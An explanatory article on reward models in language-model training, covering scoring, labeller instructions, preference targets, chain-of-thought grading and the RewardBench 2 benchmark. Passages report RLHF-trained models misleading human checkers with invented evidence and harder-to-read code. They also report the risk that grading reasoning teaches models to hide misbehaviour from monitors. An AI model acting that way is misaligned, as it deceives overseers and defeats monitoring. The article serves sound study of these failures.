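# What a reward model scores, and how its training decides what it prefers

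## What is a reward model, and in what sense does it have a goal?

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the score. Developers use it in the later stages of building a language model, and they treat a higher score as a sign of a better response. The policy is the language model that writes the responses and is trained to get higher scores.

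Reward models exist because people can often recognise a good result before they can define one. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes an early experiment in which people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from hundreds of these choices, without anyone writing a formula for it. A "helpful answer" is similarly hard to define, so developers collect people's judgements and train a reward model to predict them.

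### Where it comes in the training of a language model

The developer first pretrains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained network can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. After that, the model behaves roughly like an assistant.

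The developer then samples several responses to each of many prompts, and labellers, who may be people or other AI systems, choose the better response in each pair. The reward model is a second network that learns from these preference pairs to give the chosen response the higher score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

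In practice, developers don't always follow this order. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, counts pretraining as an optional step zero and notes that developers repeat the later steps in rounds or run them at the same time.

One widely used version of the algorithm handles scores in a fairly simple way. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes how the model was trained on reasoning tasks. The policy writes a group of 32 responses to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Responses above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. A bonus that all 32 responses earn equally therefore cancels out, and the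 policy learns only from differences in reward within the group.

Developers can also use the score without training the policy further. They can sample, say, sixteen responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one, either to show to a user or to add to a later model's training data. Lambert calls this reranking or filtering in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Whatever the reward model favours shapes the output in both uses, but selection can only pick from responses the policy has already written.

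### One prompt and two responses

The standard reward model is a language model with its last part swapped out. Take the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and two responses to it. One explains that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps in bubbles. The other claims that the flour soaks up water and swells. (The scores below are invented.)

The developer's software joins the prompt and the yeast response into one text and cuts it into tokens. The network computes a long list of numbers for each token, its hidden state, and refines it layer by layer. In a network that works from left to right, the hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the last one is the only one that has the whole response behind it. An ordinary language model would multiply this last hidden state by a large matrix to get a value for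 every token in its vocabulary, which amounts to a prediction of the next word. The reward model has a single row of weights in that place, which Lambert calls a linear head:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}}(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the final token, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned during training along with the rest of the network. The formula gives 1.4 for the yeast response and, in a separate pass, −0.3 for the flour response.

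Neither number means much alone. The usual way to interpret them is with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The difference here is 1.7, which the formula $1/(1+e^{-1.7})$ converts to a chance of about 85% that a labeller would pick the yeast response. Adding 100 to both scores would leave that chance the same. Training adjusts the network so that these predicted chances fit the labellers' actual choices.

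Responses are compared only during training; afterwards, the network scores each one on its own. Whatever the network has learned about yeast, tone and layout has to pass through the same hidden state into the same number. No part of the architecture separates what a response says (its content) from how it says it (its style), and the number comes with no explanation.

### Other sources of reward, and how developers combine them

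Lambert describes the scorer trained on comparisons as the most common reward model, but developers now draw on several kinds:

- Scorers trained on comparisons return a bare number, as in the bread example.
- AI judges are language models that follow instructions on how to assess a response and write out an assessment before giving a verdict; *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls them generative reward models and the number-only kind discriminative.
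- Rubric scorers check a response against a written list of criteria, usually with an AI judge deciding on each one, and combine the verdicts into a single number.
- Programs compare a final answer with a known solution, or run code against tests.

A program of the last kind isn't learned, so strictly speaking it isn't a reward model, though it serves the same purpose in training. For reasoning tasks, there are also outcome reward models, which predict whether the answer is correct, and process reward models, which grade each step leading to it.

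Different sources of reward are worth combining because they have different weaknesses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models trained on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. In *GLM-5*, Z.ai compares three sources that it uses together for general tasks. Rules are precise, but only for what a rule can express. Outcome reward models give steady signals efficiently, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. AI judges are harder to exploit in this way but noisier.

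Other developers divide the work differently. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a model from StepFun, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. Open-ended requests go to an AI judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response. The judge's confidence becomes a Bradley–Terry win rate, which is the reward. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each piece of the policy's work to rules, a rubric or both, and uses an AI judge if a rule check fails to run.

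*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the classic design. Its developers kept rules and test cases for easily checked tasks but replaced the scalar reward model with rubric-based data and an AI judge. The judge is the policy network itself, which they train to grade as well as to write. The developers report robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. That is their own account, and Lambert still places AI judges somewhat behind trained scorers on reward-model benchmarks, so it is too early to call the older design obsolete.

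An AI judge still relies on learned preferences. StepFun trained its judge on curated preference pairs, with a loss similar to that of a scalar reward model. Outsiders can check little of this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often document such practices only in part.

Several of these systems deliberately include style in the reward. StepFun builds a length penalty into its judge and gives no reward to responses with overconfident claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that research a question and write a report, bases 50% of the reward on a rubric, 20% on format, 20% on citations and 10% on the use of search. Z.ai added responses by expert human writers as examples of style because it found that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. Someone who saw only the resulting scores could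 easily mistake any of these choices for a defect.

### Three things that "goal" can mean

Rudner and Toner distinguish between what a system's designer wants, the proxy the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. These can differ, but people conflate them when they say that a reward model "tries to score helpfulness" or that its "real goal" is length. One of Rudner and Toner's examples is a scorer, a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before, so training rewarded similarity to past hires. The finished tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

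For a reward model, the first of these is the intended target, the property of responses the developer wants the score to track. It may be accuracy, or accuracy together with brevity and a friendly tone, and often nobody has fully specified it.

A standard reward model is trained to minimise an objective that measures how badly its scores predict the labellers' choices on a particular set of pairs. Helpfulness affects this objective only through those choices. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that the labels record approval, which can differ from what is desirable, and gives the example of a robotic hand that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching it.

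The last is the learned scoring function, the finished network that returns a number for any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. A low loss does not determine this function. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the general point that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still differ elsewhere. Which setting training reaches depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

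Only the people involved have goals; a reward model is a function that gains nothing when a score is high or correct, and it has no goal of its own to fall short of. Saying that it is "trying to score helpfulness" is acceptable shorthand for the developer's target or the training objective, as long as the speaker knows which one they mean. When the phrase describes the trained network, it assumes that training worked, which is usually what is in dispute. The mistake is more tempting with an AI judge that writes about helpfulness before giving its verdict, but that verdict can also differ from what the developer wanted.

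One training run produces the reward model, and the next uses its learned scoring function as the policy's training objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward at this second stage as misspecified whenever it ranks responses differently from the true objective, which nobody observes directly. Writing the criteria down does not remove the gap between the reward and the true objective, because rubric-based rewards also "remain proxy objectives" (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

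In the bread example, someone splits the yeast response into three bullet points without changing its content, and the score rises from 1.4 to 2.1. Under the Bradley–Terry interpretation, that 0.7 difference means labellers would pick the bulleted version over the original about two times in three. Is the higher score a bias?

If the developer is making a help-desk tool and wants answers that a hurried user can skim, the extra 0.7 may be what they want. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, name style and answer length among the things one might want to reward besides correctness. The size of the bonus could still be wrong. If it were the same for every response, the flour answer in bullet points would reach only 0.4 and still score below the yeast answer in prose. But a bulleted answer with a subtler error might well score above it.

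A different developer may care only about the explanation, while the labellers, paid by the item and short of time, kept choosing the tidier layout. A reward model that predicts those choices correctly has met its training objective. But the labels don't match what the developer wants, and more training on the same pairs would only make the model reproduce that mismatch more accurately.

Or perhaps the labellers ignored layout, but the better-informed responses in the training pairs happened to use bullet points. A scorer that relies on bullet points can fit those pairs nearly as well as one that relies on information, and the difference shows only when someone changes the layout but not the content. This developer needs new pairs, but has no reason to blame the labellers. All three developers would see the same 0.7, and none could tell from the scores alone which situation they were in.

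## What do developers want a reward model to score?

Developers rarely publish a full account of what they want a reward model to score. The closest thing is usually the instructions they give to labellers.

### The instructions, from 2019 to 2023

In one early experiment with language models, two of the four tasks targeted only style. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers an excerpt from a book and four possible continuations. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation on one task and the most "vividly descriptive" one on the other, where only physical details counted. The researchers did not ask them to judge whether the text made sense. They relied on a separate penalty for that, which grew as the policy drifted from the original language model, so the reward model covered only part of what they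 wanted. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and news articles. The researchers asked labellers to pick a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and to penalise any information that wasn't in the source. They gave no guidance on wording. The trained policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

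Labellers preferred the result to summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policies' summaries were accurate for 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the articles, against 8 and 19 for models trained to imitate human summaries. But this doesn't explain why labellers ranked copied text above what people had written. For the second explanation, the researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, because they could do it quickly. If so, copied wording earned reward because it was easy to check, although it was never part of the target.

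In the same project, a bug showed how strongly one instruction to labellers could affect the policy. The researchers had told labellers on the happiness task to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

A year later, an overlapping team at OpenAI tried to bring labellers' judgements closer to its own. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to a reader who can't see it. The team gave labellers a list of qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Style came last, but it meant only matching the style of the original post. Clarity, which ranked second, also depends partly on how a summary is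 written.

For news articles, the team told labellers to care less about how fluently the sentences ran. The human reference summaries had started out as bullet points, and the team didn't want labellers to penalise them for that. It was trying to keep a stylistic preference out of the data.

Stiennon and colleagues were less definite about length. They set a limit of 48 tokens but noted that the best length within it depends on how one trades conciseness against coverage. Their policy learned to write longer summaries. When they corrected for length, labellers' preference for the policy's summaries over human ones fell by about 5%, to roughly 65%. Since nobody had settled the trade-off in advance, it's hard to say whether the extra length was a bias.

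The team also supervised labellers much more closely. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could ask questions in a shared chat room and got feedback on their choices. On a subset of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (plus or minus 2), while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (plus or minus 4). The team had defined the task as producing summaries that were good "according to our judgments", so this was a success by its own standard, but it is weaker evidence that the summaries suited anyone else.

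*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. When labelling the reward model's training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but when evaluating the finished policy, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

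In the instructions for those evaluations, style came under helpfulness. A helpful response used clear language, didn't ramble and didn't repeat the question. The developers also wanted responses to admit uncertainty, but the trained model sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer when it had a fairly clear one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", which may have led labellers to favour hedging.

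Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A worker compared two responses and picked the more helpful or the more harmless, depending on the task. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the company collected the two kinds of data separately, and workers on the harmlessness task wrote prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Style counted to whatever extent a worker thought it helped.

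*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, June 2023), a short document, gives the most open-ended instructions. It defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Lambert adapted it partly from OpenAI's public guidelines but left out most of their detail. It includes a few specific warnings, such as those about unfinished sentences and responses that promise to do a task without doing it. A labeller who finds headings useful therefore follows these instructions by choosing the response that has them.

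### What has changed since

Labelling has become a bigger and more secretive business. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000 and covers several batches, with much of the early data thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. They agree on detailed instructions for each task, which people outside the lab don't normally see. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

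Some developers have split the overall judgement into parts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a proposal to give labellers several rules and collect a separate preference for each, and written constitutions and rubrics extend this idea. Developers can also build preference pairs without a labeller. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lower case. The developer samples one response with that request and one without it, and a program checks which response is in lower case. Style is part of the target here only because the user asked for it.

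At the other extreme, OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked them to choose one. These users have no labelling instructions, and they may be judging anything from accuracy to tone.

OpenAI has also published the Model Spec, which sets out how it intends its models to behave. Lambert points out that this still doesn't let outsiders check whether the labels or the trained model followed the developer's specification.

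### What does a choice between two responses report?

A labeller's click looks the same in every dataset, but what it means depends on the instructions. Under Lambert's 2023 instructions, labellers choose what they themselves like, while labellers in the summarisation project were supposed to judge how well a summary would serve another reader.

A labeller's choice may also be a guess at what the employer wants. Stiennon and colleagues kept labellers who agreed with them often enough and dismissed the weakest performers. The vendor in the 2019 experiments mixed test questions with known answers into the work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. A sensible labeller in either position would try to predict the approved answer. That's fine if the approved answer reflects what the developer wants, but the labeller may also pick up habits from the examples that nobody meant to teach.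 *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists whether professional workers follow their instructions or their own values among the field's open questions.

The preferences a developer collects also depend on how labellers are asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a finding that preferences inferred from ratings of single responses often conflict with those from direct comparisons, for both human and AI labellers. This suggests that labellers don't simply report a fixed ranking they already hold.

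There is a further ambiguity even when a labeller is sincere and careful. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied people who compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The usual assumption is that people favour the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead favour the clip with less regret, meaning the clip in which the agent loses less compared with the best it could have done:

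$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward collected} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given point onwards. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point per step and starts ten steps from its destination. In one clip it takes three steps towards the destination, and in another it takes three steps away. It collects −3 in both, so the usual assumption predicts that people would choose each clip equally often. But nearly anyone would choose the first. Its regret is $-10 - (-3 - 7) = 0$, while the second clip's is $-10 - (-3 - 13) = 6$. In a simple delivery game, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than reward collected.

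The two accounts agree about two complete answers to one prompt if the conversation ends there. Both answers start from the same point and nothing follows either, so the one with more reward also has less regret. The accounts differ when the conversation continues. Suppose one response to an ambiguous request is a clarifying question. The question hasn't given the user anything yet, but it may be the best move available, and a labeller might choose it for that reason. A reward model trained on the assumption that labellers choose whichever response has already delivered more value will overrate questions just for being questions.

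### Labellers who cannot check the answer

All of this depends on labellers being able to see the difference they are supposed to judge, and often they can't. If they can't tell whether an answer is true, they may label it by how plausible it sounds, even though the developer asked them to judge truthfulness.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what training does in this situation. The researchers used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and compared those verdicts with the known answers. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points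 for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. Some trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some wrote programs that were harder to read and so harder to check.

The time limit matters because people with a whole afternoon would presumably catch more of the errors, but paid labellers don't have that long either. A labeller who can't check a claim still has to choose, and may go by confident wording or a tidy layout, which are visible at a glance. Better instructions alone won't fix this, since a labeller may know exactly what the developer wants and still be unable to tell which response has it.

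### Should preferences be the target?

Suppose labellers see pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and lists, and choose the formatted version 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that matches their choices scores the formatted version about 0.4 higher. People will disagree about whether this bonus for formatting is a bias if they have different views of what preferences are for.

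Someone who thinks preferences are themselves the target will say that 0.4 is correct. They would call it a bias if the reward model gave a bonus of 1.4 instead, which would imply that labellers choose the formatted version 80% of the time, or if the labellers liked lists but the product's users didn't. This view is most convincing where there is no right answer. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. It's hard to see what could settle that apart from what readers like, so a developer who overrules them is only substituting their own taste.

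The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a 1940s result in decision theory, also gives the view some formal support. It shows that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, a single number per outcome can represent them. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. But Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for preference data, because people's choices drift over time and change with the framing. Even perfectly consistent preferences would still be those of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that they aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

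If preferences are instead treated as evidence of quality, whether the same 0.4 bonus is deserved depends on why labellers chose the formatted version. If the headings helped them find the step they needed, their choice is good evidence of quality and the bonus is deserved. If they were in a hurry and just took the tidier layout, like the labellers in the bread example, the bonus is a bias. A developer could investigate by giving labellers more time, or by asking them to use each answer before they choose.

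This view explains why developers train and correct labellers, which would be odd if whatever labellers preferred were right by definition. Some of the summarisation data supports it. Taking the majority of three labels instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if labellers were making partly independent errors about a shared target. The researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons they hadn't discussed and about 95% of those they had. Discussion may have brought up things that one of them had overlooked, though people who talk also defer to each other. But somebody must still define quality. The researchers did so in that project, but for open-ended requests there may be no group whose judgement deserves that role.

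Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. They would align an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. One reason they give is that a preference records only that someone ranks one thing above another, without the reasons and values behind the ranking. Another is that rational choice theory doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable. Similarly, people don't judge a teacher or a doctor only by how much each lesson or visit pleased them.

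By that standard, the same layout can be right in one answer and wrong in another. Numbered steps suit someone installing a printer but not someone who wants help with a condolence letter, even if most labellers chose them. A flat bonus of 0.4 for every prompt would be a bias under any standard that distinguishes between these two requests. One worry is who writes the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone concerned to negotiate it, while the InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions themselves. Someone also has to apply the standard to particular responses, and if that person is a labeller short of time, the same problems with checking arise. Preferences still matter under this approach, because what users find readable is surely relevant to how an assistant should write.

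Lambert and colleagues describe a reward model as a target for optimisation, not an accurate representation of human values. This applies whatever developers want the model to score. They observe that, in practice, developers call a reward model good when it is good for the downstream task. They recommend that developers specify what a model of preferences should and shouldn't encode, even if performance suffers in the short term.

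A bonus for headings and lists can accurately describe labellers' preferences and still be a poor thing to optimise. The labellers in the example chose plain paragraphs 40% of the time, but a policy that gains 0.4 whenever it adds headings will learn to format nearly every answer unless something else in the reward offsets that gain.

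## Which texts does a reward model judge?

The 0.4 bonus for headings in the last example came from labellers who compared complete answers to the same prompt. Developers and researchers also apply reward models to single steps of a solution, records of an agent's actions, benchmark questions and sometimes pages from novels. The meaning of a score depends on which kind of text the model scored.

### What goes in

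A reward model usually takes one prompt followed by one complete response as input. The score comes from the final token, so the model scores a response cut off halfway as if it were a finished response that ended there.

A conversation with several turns fits the same format. Everything before the assistant's latest reply counts as the prompt, and the labeller compares two versions of that reply. The earlier turns affect the score only as context. If an assistant has ended its last five replies by offering more help, a sixth offer may deserve a lower score than the first. A reward model is unlikely to learn this from training pairs that contain only short conversations.

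Some reward models also give scores at several points within a response. Lambert describes outcome reward models that predict, at every token of a solution, how likely the final answer is to be correct. In training, every token gets the same label as the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labeled correct throughout. A process reward model scores a solution at the end of each step, for example at each blank line. The label is typically 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. It applies only to that step, so a true statement that doesn't help solve the problem can still get a 1.

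An AI judge can compare several responses at once, so its verdict on one response can depend on the others, unlike a standard reward model's score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges both by giving them four responses and asking for the best, and by giving them one response at a time and asking for a rating from 1 to 10. With separate ratings, judges tended to give several responses the same number. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the first method and shuffles the four responses.

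When an agent searches the web or edits files before reporting back, the reward model's input may be a transcript of everything the agent did or only its final message. A reward model that gets only the message can't check it against the work, so a well-written report may get a higher reward than the work deserves.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and users often see only the answer. The developer has to decide whether the reward model receives the chain of thought as well as the answer.

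OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one of OpenAI's guidelines is that graders, the automated systems that score a policy's work during training, should not see the policy's step-by-step reasoning. Developers monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and if the reward depended on it, the policy might learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep misbehaving. A process reward model breaks this guideline if the steps it grades are the policy's hidden reasoning.

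Developers have sometimes given graders a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its Claude Mythos model. The error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. OpenAI found that some of its graders had also been given reasoning by accident. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of that case. The intended design alone therefore doesn't establish which text a reward model scored.

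When the reward model scores only the final answer, any reward for style applies directly only to that answer. Reinforcement learning still changes the reasoning, because it makes the whole sample, including the reasoning, more likely when the answer scores well. But repetition or private shorthand in the reasoning doesn't directly lower the score. Leaving the reasoning unscored seems fine for layout and tone, which matter mainly in the part that people read.

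Scoring only the final answer works less well for expressed confidence. Suppose a policy tries three approaches to a problem, gets three different results, picks one and writes "The answer is definitely 42." The reward model receives only that last sentence, so it can't penalise the mismatch between "definitely" and the guesswork behind it. If labellers also saw only final answers, they couldn't penalise such mismatches either. A developer who follows OpenAI's guideline has to address this another way, such as by checking how often confident answers are right.

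### Four collections of text

People who ask what a reward model prefers may be thinking of any of four collections of text, and they often use evidence from one to make claims about another.

The first texts a reward model judges are the pairs of responses used to train it. Malik and colleagues trained many of their reward models on two sets of pairs. The Tulu mix contains about 270,000 pairs of responses from a wide range of language models, with GPT-4o choosing the better response in each. The Skywork mix contains about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. For a pair in the training set, the difference in scores is an estimate of how likely the labeller was to choose each response. This estimate makes the model look more accurate than it is, because training has already adjusted the network to fit the labeller's choice.

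During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's outputs. Usually no labeller has seen these responses, so the score predicts what a labeller would have chosen. The score is also the policy's reward, so the outputs change during training and may become very different from the responses in the reward model's training pairs.

The builders of a benchmark choose its test distribution by selecting the prompts and collecting the responses. They also decide which responses count as right. Usually only the order of the scores matters, and the result is the percentage of prompts on which the reward model gives a right response the highest score. That percentage applies to other prompts and responses only as far as they resemble the benchmark's.

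Finally, people give chat reward models texts they were never meant to score, such as human essays, another model's rough drafts, or single words, to see what the network has absorbed from its starting model. If no labeller compared anything similar, the score only shows how the learned function happens to extend beyond its training data. Another model's draft of a chat answer may be similar enough to the training responses for the score to be useful, but a single word is much less similar.

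Suppose that adding bullet points raises the score by 0.4 in each collection of texts. In the training pairs, this increase may reflect labellers choosing bulleted responses about 60% of the time. In reinforcement learning, it gives the policy a reason to use more bullet points. On a benchmark, it could raise or lower the reward model's accuracy, depending on whether the right responses tend to have bullet points. If the text is a Victorian essay that someone has split into bullet points, the increase shows how the network responds to bullets but is very little evidence of what labellers prefer.

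### Whose responses make up the pairs?

An on-policy pair consists of two responses sampled from the policy itself, while an off-policy pair comes from other models. Off-policy pairs are convenient because public datasets contain many of them, and they cover a wider variety of writing. On-policy pairs are closer to the comparisons that matter in reinforcement learning, which are between several responses from one model.

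In the bread example, a dataset drawn from strong and weak models might contain many pairs in which one response is as clearly better as the yeast response is than the flour one. A reward model can get most of these pairs right by penalising gross errors, or even by rewarding fluent prose if the stronger models also write better. Suppose the policy always mentions yeast, and its responses differ only in whether they correctly explain how the dough holds the gas. The reward model may be poor at comparing these responses, because it was trained on easier comparisons.

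On-policy pairs also become partly off-policy as the policy improves, because its old mistakes become rare and it makes new ones that labellers haven't yet compared. So developers collect new comparisons from the improved policy and retrain the reward model on them. Malik and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of this practice, and note that the improved policy can serve as the new reward model's starting model.

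The source of the training pairs can also affect which models' responses score well. The Tulu mix includes responses from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on this mix ranked Tulu responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork mix did. Familiar phrasing may partly explain this, though the two mixes also differ in other ways.

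### RewardBench 2

The first widely used benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has already trained on them. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The final score is the average over six subsets:

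- Factuality (475 prompts): wrong responses contain factual errors. Some errors arose naturally, and others came from models told to make subtle mistakes.
- Precise instruction following (160): wrong responses break a constraint that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Math (183): wrong responses reach an incorrect answer. The researchers checked every example by hand.
- Safety (450): the right response declines a request, at least in part, and the wrong ones comply.
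- Focus (495): wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.
- Ties (102): many answers are right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the gaps among right answers.

Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model Malik and colleagues list averaged 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

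When the researchers built versions of the factuality subset with wrong responses made in different ways, reward models had the most trouble with naturally occurring errors and less with errors a model had made on request. A benchmark containing only errors made on request would therefore have overstated how well reward models catch the mistakes a policy actually makes.

Malik and colleagues used right and wrong answers because they thought human preferences were too subjective for the benchmark. They still had to make some judgement calls. In one safety example, the response marked as right refuses to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, but a developer could reasonably want a model to explain it. The benchmark tests little about style beyond explicit constraints, so a reward model could give a large bonus for headings and still score well, as long as the bonus rarely outweighed correctness.

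The researchers first tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs at best-of-n selection, a form of reranking. They used a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and general instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected from these responses. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

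That correlation is high, but the conditions favoured it. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. In tests where stronger models generated the responses, so many of the 16 were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference.

Reinforcement learning gave a different picture. The researchers trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models, using a standard algorithm called PPO, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The policy started at 54.1. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

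| Reward model's starting model | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

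(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selecting responses, but training with it barely improved the policy. Nine reward models from the Tulu line, all trained on Tulu pairs, scored from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark, yet each brought the policy to around 60. The benchmark identified very bad reward models, but among decent ones its score was almost useless for predicting the result of training.

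Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. They call a reward model from another lineage "off-policy", which is a different use of the term from "off-policy pairs". Two models need more than a shared pretrained network to count as the same lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model both start from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, so choosing a reward model from the same broad family would not have avoided the problem.

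The evidence for this is suggestive but thin, because only three of the 17 reward models started from Llama Instruct and the researchers tested only one policy. They got the same gap with a second setting of the training algorithm, but they left out reward models that cut text into tokens differently, which are awkward to use in this kind of training. They don't establish why lineage matters. They attribute the weaker result in the table's third row to a mismatch between the prompts in the Skywork pairs and those in PPO, but the Skywork pairs also contain other models' responses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

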